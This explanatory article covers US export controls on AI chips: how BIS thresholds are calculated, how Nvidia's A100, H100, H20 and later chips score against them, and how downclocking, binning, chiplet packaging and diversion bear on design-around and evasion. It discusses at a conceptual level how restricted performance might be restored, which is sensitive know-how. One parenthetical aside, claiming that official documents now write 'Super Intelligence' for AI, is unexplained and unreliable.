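# Can AI chip export controls be evaded by downclocking, binning or combining chiplets? How to judge a chip, and what evasion means for enforcement

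## What the controls restrict and how a chip's speed is set

US export controls on AI chips require a government licence to send certain high-performance processors to certain countries and companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces them. It published the first set in October 2022, rewrote the performance limits a year later and has amended the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. BIS defines the restricted chips by numerical limits, chiefly on how much arithmetic a chip can do per second, and this control does not cover chips that fall below them.

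That leaves chipmakers room to manoeuvre. They can set a chip to run slower than its silicon allows, switch part of it off, or divide one large processor into several small ones. If the lost speed comes back after the sale, the buyer ends up with more computing power than BIS meant to allow. Judging that risk takes some knowledge of the law and more knowledge of how companies make chips.

### Who needs a licence, and why

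A chip that requires a licence can still be exported if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves the seller's application under its published review policy. "Presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case by case" means that officials weigh each application on its facts. Until January 2026 BIS presumed denial for advanced chips bound for China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* then moved the H200, a data-centre AI chip from the American designer Nvidia, to case-by-case review. The change also covers equivalent and weaker chips, on conditions that include commercial availability in the United States.

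The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers chips that foreign factories make with certain US technology, software or equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), nobody can produce the most advanced chips without such inputs, so a processor that never enters the United States can still need US government permission.

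The controls are strictest for Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* defines as those under a US arms embargo. China is the most important of these for AI chips, and for these purposes it includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Cuba. Suppliers need a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places, including its subsidiaries in other countries.

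In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the licence requirement to other countries that it groups under national security and missile technology concerns, apart from close partners, because chips were reaching China through third countries. It would generally approve sales to those countries. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients in those five countries that are headquartered in the US need no licence if the exporter reports the sales monthly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) includes the United Arab Emirates among the destinations that need a licence, with an exception for preapproved entities. The 2026 rule also covers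 rented computing power, so a foreign data centre that supplies large amounts of it to Chinese companies can now need a licence even though no chip crosses a border.

Throughout, the controls have targeted chips that can train large AI models. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers using vast quantities of data, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) tied the controls to China's military modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. A year later the agency added that models trained on such chips could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and speed up military planning and logistics.

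Someone who commented on the 2022 rule objected that China's military systems rely mainly on older, Chinese-made chips, which the controls hardly touch. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded this for some weapons and replied that hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers that help to design other advanced weapons, do need advanced chips. The two positions are less opposed than they look. A missile can carry an old chip and still owe its design to a new one. Nor does BIS worry only about training: in the 2023 rule it named China's deployment of advanced AI models alongside their development. (Official US documents now write "Super Intelligence" for AI.)

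### Where a chip's speed comes from

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Thousands of small circuits called arithmetic units do this work, at a pace set by the chip's clock. Peak speed is the number of units, times the operations each unit completes per tick, times the ticks per second. Suppose a chip has 20,000 units, each doing one multiplication and one addition per tick, and runs at 1.5 billion ticks per second (1.5 gigahertz). Its peak is 20,000 × 2 × 1.5 billion, or 60 trillion operations per second. Lowering the clock to 1.2 gigahertz would cut the peak to 48 trillion, and so would switching off a fifth of the units instead.

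BIS uses this figure to calculate total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each number). If the invented chip works on 16-bit numbers, its TPP is 960, well below the 4,800 that puts a data-centre chip in the strictest tier. The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. BIS added this measure in 2023 because a buyer could otherwise match a restricted chip by collecting many small ones.

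Downclocking means running or rating a chip at a lower frequency than its silicon can sustain. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and the power that a chip's circuits use in switching rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. If voltage has to rise in step with the clock, switching power grows roughly as the cube of clock speed, so a 20% cut in clock speed reduces switching power by almost half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51). Makers therefore have good commercial reasons to sell chips below the fastest speed the silicon can sustain, and the same silicon may appear in several products at several speeds.

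Real programs often run below a chip's peak speed because the units sit idle waiting for data. Modern AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. Suppose a program needs one byte from memory for every 20 operations. To run it at its peak of 60 trillion operations per second, the invented chip would need 3 trillion bytes per second from memory. If the memory delivers half of that, the chip runs the program at 30 trillion operations per second.

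Halving the clock would halve the chip's TPP without slowing that program, provided the memory kept its pace. This is a problem for anyone who relies on TPP, which does not account for memory bandwidth. BIS partly addressed memory in December 2024, when it began controlling certain HBM as a separate item.

Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, matters for the same reason on a larger scale. Developers split the training of a large model across thousands of processors, which must keep sharing partial results. If the links are slow, fast processors are left idle until the data arrives. The 2022 control included a test of this rate, but the limits BIS adopted in October 2023 are set in TPP and performance density.

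### From wafer to server

A large AI processor passes through several companies' hands, and at nearly every stage somebody can lower its performance or raise it.

A chip is made at a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints many copies of the design on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Each copy is called a die once it is cut out, and a wafer has room for about sixty of the largest dies. The design determines how many arithmetic units a die has. Later stages can disable some of these units but cannot add any.

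The dies are then tested. Tiny defects spoil some part of many large dies, so designers include more arithmetic units than the product needs and have the faulty ones switched off. Binning means sorting dies by quality and selling some with parts switched off or at lower speeds. The tester records which parts of the chip are enabled by blowing fuses, which are one-time electrical settings in the silicon. Binning lets a maker sell dies it would otherwise discard, but the maker can also disable working units to fill an order for a cheaper model or to bring a score under an export limit.

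Packaging can instead raise performance. A package is the finished component that holds one or more dies, often with memory, and is sold as a chip. Chiplets are dies designed to work with other dies inside one package. An outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) often does the packaging after the foundry has made the dies. Packaging is the last step at which anyone can add arithmetic units to a chip.

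Enforcement is harder when one company makes the dies and another, known as an OSAT, packages them. A foundry that does not control the packaging may never see the product its dies end up in. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a customer who orders a die with slightly fewer transistors than the count that triggers extra checks, then has an OSAT build it into a packaged item above the limits. Contracts can forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file, working out the performance can be hard. BIS therefore put more weight on two things that companies can check: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows immediately, and the transistor count, which the foundry and OSAT can confirm between them.

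Finally, a manufacturer mounts the package on a board with its power supply and cooling, and puts the boards into a server. Good cooling lets a chip hold a high clock speed for longer, and software sets the clock within the range the hardware allows. ECCN 3A090, an entry on the US control list, defines restricted chips by performance, and 4A090 covers computers and boards that contain them. Both entries depend on the performance of a single chip, so one chip over the limit brings a whole server under 4A090. A server full of chips just below the limit stays outside that entry, although older rules on a computer's total performance may still apply.

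### Five kinds of limit

When a seller says that a chip runs below the threshold, a good deal depends on what keeps it there. From weakest to strongest:

1. A figure on a data sheet. The maker states a speed and nothing in the hardware enforces it. AMD (2026) warns, in the sheet of export metrics for its EPYC server processors, that firmware upgrades and other changes may make the information inaccurate. Those are general-purpose processors and the wording is a standard disclaimer, but it is a fair account of what a printed figure can guarantee.
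2. A driver setting. The driver is software on the host computer that passes work to the chip. Whoever runs the computer normally decides which driver it uses.
3. Signed firmware. Firmware is low-level software on the device that sets clocks, power and features. When the maker signs it, the device runs only firmware with a valid cryptographic signature, so an owner cannot simply substitute another version.
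4. A blown fuse. The setting is in the silicon and a software update does not reverse it.
5. Circuitry that is not there. If the design has no further arithmetic units, there is nothing on the die to switch back on.

This ranking is a rule of thumb. Signed firmware may stop every outsider, but the maker can still lift the limit with an update, so an official has to ask who could remove a restriction as well as how hard it would be. A fuse only stores a value that some other part of the chip has to read and act on. The limit may be very strong if a circuit does this, but if ordinary firmware reads the fuse and decides what to enable, the limit is only about as secure as the firmware.

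### Design-around, evasion and diversion

People use these words loosely, and the differences decide whether anyone has broken the law.

A design-around is a lawful product designed to fall below a threshold. After the 2022 rule, for example, Nvidia openly sold slower versions of its AI chips for the Chinese market. If BIS objects to such a product, its remedy is to change the threshold, as it did in 2023 after learning that some unrestricted chips were nearly as capable as restricted ones for training AI models.

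Evasion means obtaining controlled performance unlawfully, by making false statements about a chip, modifying or recombining parts, or diverting chips. A designer who tells a foundry that a die falls below the limits, knowing that it exceeds them, is evading the controls even if the chip itself is ordinary.

Diversion, the form of evasion that needs no engineering, means sending a controlled chip to a forbidden user or country without a licence. For example, a trader might buy restricted processors for a data centre in one country and quietly ship them on to China. There are signs that this happens. *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment of the controls by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes Chinese military and affiliated institutions buying Nvidia's H100, then its most advanced chip, in small batches from sources inside China. These purchases are evidence that the chips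 reached China, but they do not establish the route.

A chip can also change category after it leaves the factory. A maker may lawfully sell a slowed or cut-down processor, and a later owner may then try to restore the lost performance. Downclocking is the simplest case, where the question is whether the buyer can turn the clock back up. With binning, the question is whether anyone can re-enable the parts that the maker switched off, and whether those parts work. With chiplets, it is whether a buyer can get dies that each score below the limits and have them packaged into a chip that scores above them.

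## Calculating a chip's score under the US thresholds

Whether a chip falls under ECCN 3A090 depends mainly on two numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. Anyone with a good data sheet can work out both in a few minutes, partly because the Bureau of Industry and Security simplified the calculation when it rewrote the thresholds in 2023. A commenter on the 2022 rule had complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, though the Bureau disagreed.

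*The Commerce Control List* on eCFR, the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations, shows the entry as it stood on 12 August 2026. A technical note below the thresholds contains the formulas and two sentences on peak speed. Most of the argument about downclocking depends on those two sentences.

### Counting the arithmetic

The basic unit is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). BIS uses "MacTOPS" for the peak number of these a chip can do per second, in trillions. The formula is:

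TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The hypothetical chip that scored 960 earlier does 30 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, and 2 × 30 × 16 also gives 960. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of their TPPs.

The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Data sheets normally include this doubling already, so the same chip's data sheet would list 60 trillion operations per second. The 2 must be applied when starting from the number of arithmetic units, but not when starting from a figure that already includes it. A mistake in either direction changes the score by a factor of two, for example from 2,400 to 4,800.

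Bit length means the length of the longest input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers by 16-bit numbers counts as 16-bit. Including bit length makes scores in different number formats roughly comparable. Many AI chips do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so they get the same score in either format. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, which both give a score of 4,800.

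When a chip's score differs between number formats, the highest score counts. For example, a chip that performs 140 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 320 trillion at 8 bits scores 2,240 and 2,560, so the maker has to use 2,560.

The large grids of numbers inside AI models often contain many zeros, and some chips save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Makers often advertise the resulting speed, "with sparsity", which can be double the ordinary one. If a chip can process both sparse grids (those with many zeros) and dense ones, its score uses the dense figure, which assumes no skipping. This somewhat favors makers, since a customer whose model has the right pattern of zeros does get more work out of the chip. But the gain depends on the customer's data, and it would be odd for a chip's legal status to depend on that.

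The separate control on high-bandwidth memory, paragraph 3A090.c, covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its package or stack. It does not apply to memory in the same package as a processor if the package's dominant function is processing. A finished AI chip could therefore get the same score with slow or very fast memory.

### Dividing by the silicon

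Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area, which is the total area of its logic dies made with non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it. Foundries generally adopted them at around the 16/14-nanometre generation, so the processor dies in modern AI chips count in full. Memory dies and logic dies made with older, planar processes do not count. If they did, a maker could lower a chip's density by adding a large piece of cheap, old silicon to the package.

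A chip made entirely with planar transistors has no applicable die area, so its performance density can't be calculated. It could still meet the total processing performance threshold of 4,800, which does not depend on density.

Die area includes the parts of a chip that the maker has switched off, so disabling arithmetic units lowers the chip's performance density. Suppose one company takes an 800-square-millimetre die and disables arithmetic units until its TPP is 2,300. Its density is then 2.9, and 3A090 does not cover it. If a second company designs a 400-square-millimetre die with the same TPP, its density is 5.75, and 3A090 does cover it. A reasonable defence of this difference is that large dies are expensive, so a buyer who wants to accumulate computing power gets less for the money. But the density test favours chips whose disabled units might be restored over equally fast chips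 that have none.

### Where the lines fall

There are two tiers, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and a chip can enter each of them in two ways.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 |

The density limits imply minimum die areas. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both tiers however small it is. Between 1,600 and 2,400, a chip stays outside only if its density is below 3.2, which requires more than 500 square millimetres of silicon at a TPP of 1,600 and more than 750 near 2,400. Between 2,400 and 4,800, the density must be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres. The machines that print chips cannot ordinarily make a single die much larger than about 850 square millimetres.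 For a data-centre chip with one modern die, the ceiling is therefore 2,400 in practice, and only very large dies can reach it.

The stricter tier, 3A090.a, works similarly. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has a die area of about 811 square millimetres, so any smaller die falls under 3A090.a on density before its TPP reaches 4,800. A 500-square-millimetre die does so at a TPP of 2,960.

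Data-centre chips in both tiers require a licence for export to China. Those in the milder tier, 3A090.b, may qualify for licence exceptions, which let a company ship without an individual licence if it meets certain conditions. Data-centre chips in 3A090.a do not qualify for these exceptions.

The rules above are for data-centre chips. A chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres falls under neither tier if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its density. At 4,800 or above, it falls under 3A090.a even if it is for gamers, although exceptions may be available. For a gaming card, then, only TPP matters, and Nvidia reduced the performance of its RTX 4090 D, a graphics card for the Chinese market, to stay below 4,800. Putting an excluded chip into a server does not bring the server under 4A090.

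This part of the test depends on what the maker intends and advertises, so no physical measurement can settle it. Customers can put gaming cards in a data centre. Two products could use the same silicon but differ in status because the company sells one to gamers and the other to cloud providers.

### Scoring the A100, H100 and H20

The calculations below use three Nvidia data-centre processors. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 is its much faster successor, and the H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule. The inputs are commonly quoted specifications, but a company classifying its own chip would take them from its engineering documents.

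| Chip | Peak at 16 bits, dense (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

The A100 exceeds the strict tier's threshold of 4,800 by 4% and its density threshold of 5.92 by about 2%. It looks very much as though BIS deliberately set both thresholds just below this chip.

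The main risk of error with the H100 is using its performance with sparsity. Nvidia advertises almost 2,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with sparsity, which would give a TPP above 31,000. The correct, dense figure gives about 15,800. The November 2026 rule on remote access allows a rough outside check, because it sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for data centres. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is 16,000 each, which is close to the dense figure given the rounding.

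The H20's die is as large as the H100's, but its TPP is 15% as high. Its TPP is 32 points, or a little over 1%, below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold that applies at lower TPPs. If Nvidia had achieved the same TPP with a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have fallen under 3A090.b.

Raising the H20's clock by 1.4% would increase its rated speed from 148 to 150 trillion operations per second. It would then score exactly 2,400 and need a licence for China on its score alone.

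### Which clock counts

So the score depends heavily on which speed goes into the formula. A chip has a typical speed under load, a higher "boost" speed that it can reach when power and temperature allow, and perhaps an even higher speed that the maker does not advertise.

According to the eCFR, classifiers must calculate the rate at "its maximum value theoretically possible" and assume that this is "the highest value the manufacturer claims in annual or brochure" ("annual" is presumably a slip for "a manual").

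The score must therefore use boost speed, not typical speed. The A100 can do 110,592 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, and its 312 trillion operations per second corresponds to a boost clock of 1.41 gigahertz. At 1.1 gigahertz, its TPP would be about 3,890 and its density 4.7, which would put it in the milder tier, but Nvidia cannot advertise the chip at 1.41 gigahertz and score it at 1.1. Real programs run well below the peak, but that does not change the score.

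It is harder to score a chip that can run faster than its maker claims. Suppose a maker sells a chip at 1.2 gigahertz and claims no higher speed anywhere, but the silicon could run at 1.8. On one reading of the rule, the chip is scored at the claimed 1.2. On the other, the claim is only a starting assumption, and an official with evidence that the chip can run at 1.8 should score it at 1.8, because that speed is theoretically possible.

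The wording gives the official some support, because people normally assume things only until they learn otherwise. But the only method BIS has given for finding a theoretical maximum is to look up the maker's claim. It has not specified a voltage, a temperature or a test program, and almost any chip will briefly run faster than its rating if cooled enough. A maker could fairly complain if BIS scored its products at speeds that no customer could use. In ordinary classification work, then, the score will be based on the maker's highest claimed speed, and a chip that the maker has slowed will get the lower score.

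BIS addresses software limits more directly elsewhere on the same list. Entry 3A225 covers frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors and matter for nuclear proliferation. A note there requires classifiers to consider both hardware and software constraints on performance. Entry 3D202 controls software specially designed to "enhance or release" the performance of such equipment. So a software limit counts in the exporter's favour, and the software that would remove it can itself need a licence. 3A090 has no such note, so a chipmaker cannot tell from the entry whether a software limit lowers a chip's score, or whether the limit has to be hard to remove.

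The strength of a speed limit has no effect on a chip's TPP. A maker could print a lower speed on the data sheet and do nothing else, or fix the limit permanently in the silicon, and TPP would be the same, even though the two chips clearly pose different risks.

How much a maker can gain from a lower clock depends on the product. If Nvidia had rated the A100 at 1.35 gigahertz, about 4% slower, its TPP would have been about 4,780 and its density 5.8, which would only have moved it from the strict tier for data-centre chips to the milder one. To get out of both, its clock would have had to fall below about 0.68 gigahertz, less than half its rated speed. An H100 would have to lose 85% of its speed. Makers are unlikely to slow a chip that much, so for powerful data-centre chips most of any reduction will probably come from switching off arithmetic units. For a gaming chip that scores slightly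 above 4,800, lowering the clock by a few per cent is enough to leave the control completely.

The claimed peak speed and the claimed market therefore rest on the maker's word. Die area and manufacturing process are easier for others to confirm, because the foundry knows them. Since a designer can misstate a chip's performance to the foundry, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a presumption in January 2025, based largely on transistor counts, that advanced dies belong in 3A090.a. That presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies, so everyone else still starts from the data sheet.

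### Scoring several dies in one package

Whoever classifies a chip adds up the TPP of every processing unit on the "integrated circuit", a term that covers a package with several dies. A 2001 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* included multichip integrated circuits among its examples of integrated circuits. The current text also suggests this reading, since the transistor test for foundries and packagers applies to the final packaged circuit.

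Suppose a chiplet has a TPP of 1,200 and an area of 150 square millimetres. Its density is 8, which is high, but its TPP is below 1,600, so on its own it is outside both tiers. A package containing two of these chiplets has a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres. Its density is still 8, but its TPP is now above 1,600, so it is in 3A090.a. Adding identical dies always raises the TPP and leaves the density unchanged.

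Other dies in the package can change the density. Many designs include a separate die that handles traffic in and out of the chip and does little arithmetic. If the package above also had a 400-square-millimetre die of this kind with non-planar transistors, the applicable area would rise to 700 square millimetres and the density would drop to 3.4, which would put the package in 3A090.b. If a foundry made the extra die with an older planar process, its area would not count and the package would stay in 3A090.a.

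Two packages on one circuit board are a different matter, because each is its own integrated circuit with its own score.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The formula and the tiers were the same in August 2026 as in February 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a corrected version of the whole entry. The "annual" error also remained. Between those dates, BIS added the United Arab Emirates to the destinations for which 3A090.b exports need a licence. It also gave certain chip designers until the end of 2026, instead of April, to apply for approval to keep vouching for their chips to foundries.

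The rule of 19 November 2026 made larger changes. According to Holland & Knight, it replaced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips with more targeted ones and removed two license exceptions, one of them for chips with low processing performance. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes mentions a new formula or new tiers. But the rule does amend the part of the regulations that contains 3A090, so anyone classifying a chip now should use the amended entry rather than a copy saved in August.

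The January 2026 policy on the H200 and similar chips has its own performance ceiling, but the ceiling only affects how officials review a licence application. A company has to classify the chip before it applies.

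## Chips redesigned to fall below the line

A chipmaker can do these calculations before it designs a chip, so the test of a threshold is how good a chip a competent engineer could build just below it. That depends mostly on which aspects of performance the threshold doesn't measure.

BIS has drawn the line for China in three different ways since October 2022. Each time, Nvidia soon had a chip just below it.

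### 2022: slower links, same arithmetic

In the first version of ECCN 3A090, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its performance score, an earlier form of TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic with its own memory. ICLE, a law and economics institute, likewise describes the initial controls as aimed at both interconnect bandwidth and computing performance. Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a maker could avoid the licence requirement by designing it to miss either one, and would naturally choose the one its customers cared about less.

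The table gives Nvidia's commonly quoted specifications for the chips concerned. The links are NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between its processors.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 (for China, 2022) | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 (for China, 2023) | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 (for China, 2024) | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

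To get the H100 below 4,800, Nvidia would have had to remove 70% of its arithmetic capacity. Instead, it cut the number of NVLink connections by more than half. Each connection carries 50 gigabytes per second. The H800 has eight working connections, down from eighteen on the H100, and the A800 has eight, down from twelve on the A100, so both chips have 400 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. BIS counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except memory, which includes the connection to the host computer. That connection adds 64 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 128 for the H800, bringing the totals to 464 and 528, both under 600.

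In an invented example, one step of a training run on H100s takes 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 milliseconds of exchanging results. If the chips exchange data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, the exchange takes 22.5 milliseconds and the whole step goes from 110 to 122.5, which is 11% longer. Some training methods exchange far more data, but programmers can hide part of the delay by letting the chips compute while the data travels. Cutting the regulated transfer rate by more than half may therefore reduce useful speed by a tenth or less. BIS came to much the same view in 2023.

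BIS anticipated that a chipmaker might use a driver setting to limit a chip's interconnect speed, so the 2022 entry covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second as well as those that already did. When Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the rule, it told reporters that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. BIS removed the wording about programmability along with the interconnect test a year later.

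The line also affected Chinese chip designers, because TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, needed a US licence to make chips above it for Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported in November 2022 that the e-commerce group Alibaba and the start-up Biren were slowing down their most advanced designs so that TSMC could keep making them. Biren's published transfer rate for its BR100 processor fell by 10%, from 640 to 576 gigabytes per second. Biren advertised the chip as doing about as much arithmetic as an H100.

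The Biren case is more worrying than the A800. Nvidia had a brand to protect, a large legal department and good reason to expect BIS to take one of its chips apart. With Biren, TSMC had to judge whether its customer's revised transfer rate was true of the actual chip and would stay true. In October 2023 BIS put Biren on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, so the requirement no longer depended on the chip's transfer rate.

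### 2023: paying in silicon

The October 2023 rule removed the interconnect condition, so a fast chip could no longer avoid the controls by having slow links. The A800 and H800, whose computing performance had not been reduced, needed a licence for export to China from then on.

A TPP limit of 4,800 alone would have left an obvious workaround. Nvidia could have sold chips scoring 4,799, and 3.3 of them would have matched the computing power of an H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that also limiting performance density prevents this.

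The density limits set a minimum die area for each unit of computing performance that a maker sells without a licence, but they don't prevent such sales. The next table uses the minimum die areas for unlicensed chips to calculate the silicon needed to match one H100, which has a die area of 814 square millimetres.

| Chip just below | Chips needed to match one H100 | Smallest die area for each (mm²) | Total die area (mm²) |
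|---|---|---|---|
| TPP 4,800, density 1.6 | 3.3 | 3,000 | 9,900 |
| TPP 2,400, density 3.2 | 6.6 | 750 | 4,900 |
| TPP 1,600, any density | 9.9 | 82, at the H100's density | 814 |

In the top row, a maker would have to put four of the largest possible dies in a package to get less than a third of an H100. That would be a very poor product, so the limit works well there. The middle row uses about six times the silicon of an H100. The bottom row uses no extra silicon, but ten small processors need ten packages and ten sets of memory, and they have to share results over links where the H100 uses wires on its own die. The density measure is therefore a serious obstacle for mid-sized chips but not for small ones, and it doesn't count how many chips a customer buys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the general point that the controls depend on stopping restricted buyers from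 aggregating weaker chips, but do not themselves provide a means of doing so.

Nvidia prepared three chips, each just under a different limit. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400. The L20, a smaller card, has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, which is 2% below the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a density of 5.2, but its TPP of about 1,540 is below the 1,600 threshold. These scores strongly suggest that the engineers started from the limits rather than from customers' needs.

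The H20, the most important of these chips, passes because its die is large. Nvidia already had that die from the H100 and needed only to switch most of it off. (Whether a buyer could switch it back on is a separate question, about fuses.) A company designing from scratch would have to pay for nearly as much silicon to sell a chip with the same score. The doctoral thesis *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025) calls the current rules counterintuitive to the way architects normally design chips, and the H20 is the clearest case. Architects try to reduce die area because it adds cost, but a larger die makes it easier to meet the density limit.

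### What the H20 kept

The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100 and connects to other chips just as fast. Nvidia had reduced the chip's arithmetic performance, which BIS now measured, without reducing either of these.

To see how much that matters, consider a chip running a language model after training, which is called inference. The chip first reads the user's whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time (decode). Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training sets, each stored in one byte. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion. Dividing TPP by 8 gives the H100 about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H20 296 trillion.

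For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the prefill arithmetic takes 0.14 seconds on the H100 and 0.95 seconds on the H20, nearly seven times as long. During decode, the chip has to fetch all 70 billion bytes from memory for each new token, which takes 20.9 milliseconds on the H100 and 17.5 on the H20. The arithmetic for that token takes less than half a millisecond on either chip. For a single user, the H20 therefore generates tokens about 19% faster than the H100, despite having 15% of its TPP.

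This makes the H20 look somewhat better than it is, because data centres serve many users at once. A chip can read the model's parameters from memory once for many users, but each user adds more arithmetic. On these figures, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. Users also need memory for their conversations. After loading this model, an 80-gigabyte H100 has 10 gigabytes left and a 96-gigabyte H20 has 26, which helps the H20 unless the customer needs a second chip anyway.

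Training is closer to prefill. The chip processes whole passages at once, most of the work is arithmetic, and the results then have to travel between chips. The 2023 thresholds therefore hurt a Chinese company training a large model much more than a company using one to answer customers' questions. That was a reasonable choice for BIS when it worried mostly about training, but it also worried about deployment, and the H20 was a very good chip for that.

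*Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a paper arguing that hardware controls are futile, puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance. That figure cannot refer to peak arithmetic performance, because the H20 has 15% of the H100's. Any single percentage is misleading, since the H20 delivers 15% or 119% of the H100's performance on the invented model above, depending on the phase.

### 2025: the memory limit, and what came after

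BIS can tell a named company by letter that certain products need a licence, without publishing a new rule. It did this for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. According to Nvidia's disclosure, the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of them. The H20's score was still below 2,400, and the published thresholds still did not cover it.

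Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. AMD warned of a charge of up to $800 million over the MI308, its own chip for China. The Next Platform's *China Export Controls Whack AMD Datacenter GPU Business* (2025) put AMD's data-centre revenue at $3.67 billion for the first quarter, so the charge could equal more than a fifth of that quarter's revenue.

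Reuters later reported that the new test limited memory bandwidth to 1.4 terabytes per second, about a third of the H20's. Nvidia's next chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used cheaper memory of the kind found in gaming cards and had a bandwidth of 1.398 terabytes per second, just under the limit.

The 6000D was Nvidia's third redesign to fall below the line, and it did worse than the earlier ones. Large Chinese companies showed little interest in it. A designer that has to cut both arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth has little to offer, at least to customers running large language models.

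Three months after the halt, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that H20 sales could resume, according to Becher (2025), *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Most of the orders did not return because Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers instead. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic performance and has 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It exceeds the H20 on both measures, which leaves buyers little reason to choose the H20.

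The January 2026 policy that put this into effect limits TPP to below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth to below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X meets both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The published rules for processors therefore now include memory bandwidth, though only as a condition for case-by-case review.

The policy also caps shipments to China and Macau at half of what the company ships to US customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Redesigning a chip cannot get around this kind of cap, because it applies to the number of chips sold rather than their features.

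In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China has also restricted imports of the H200 to encourage the use of Chinese processors. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

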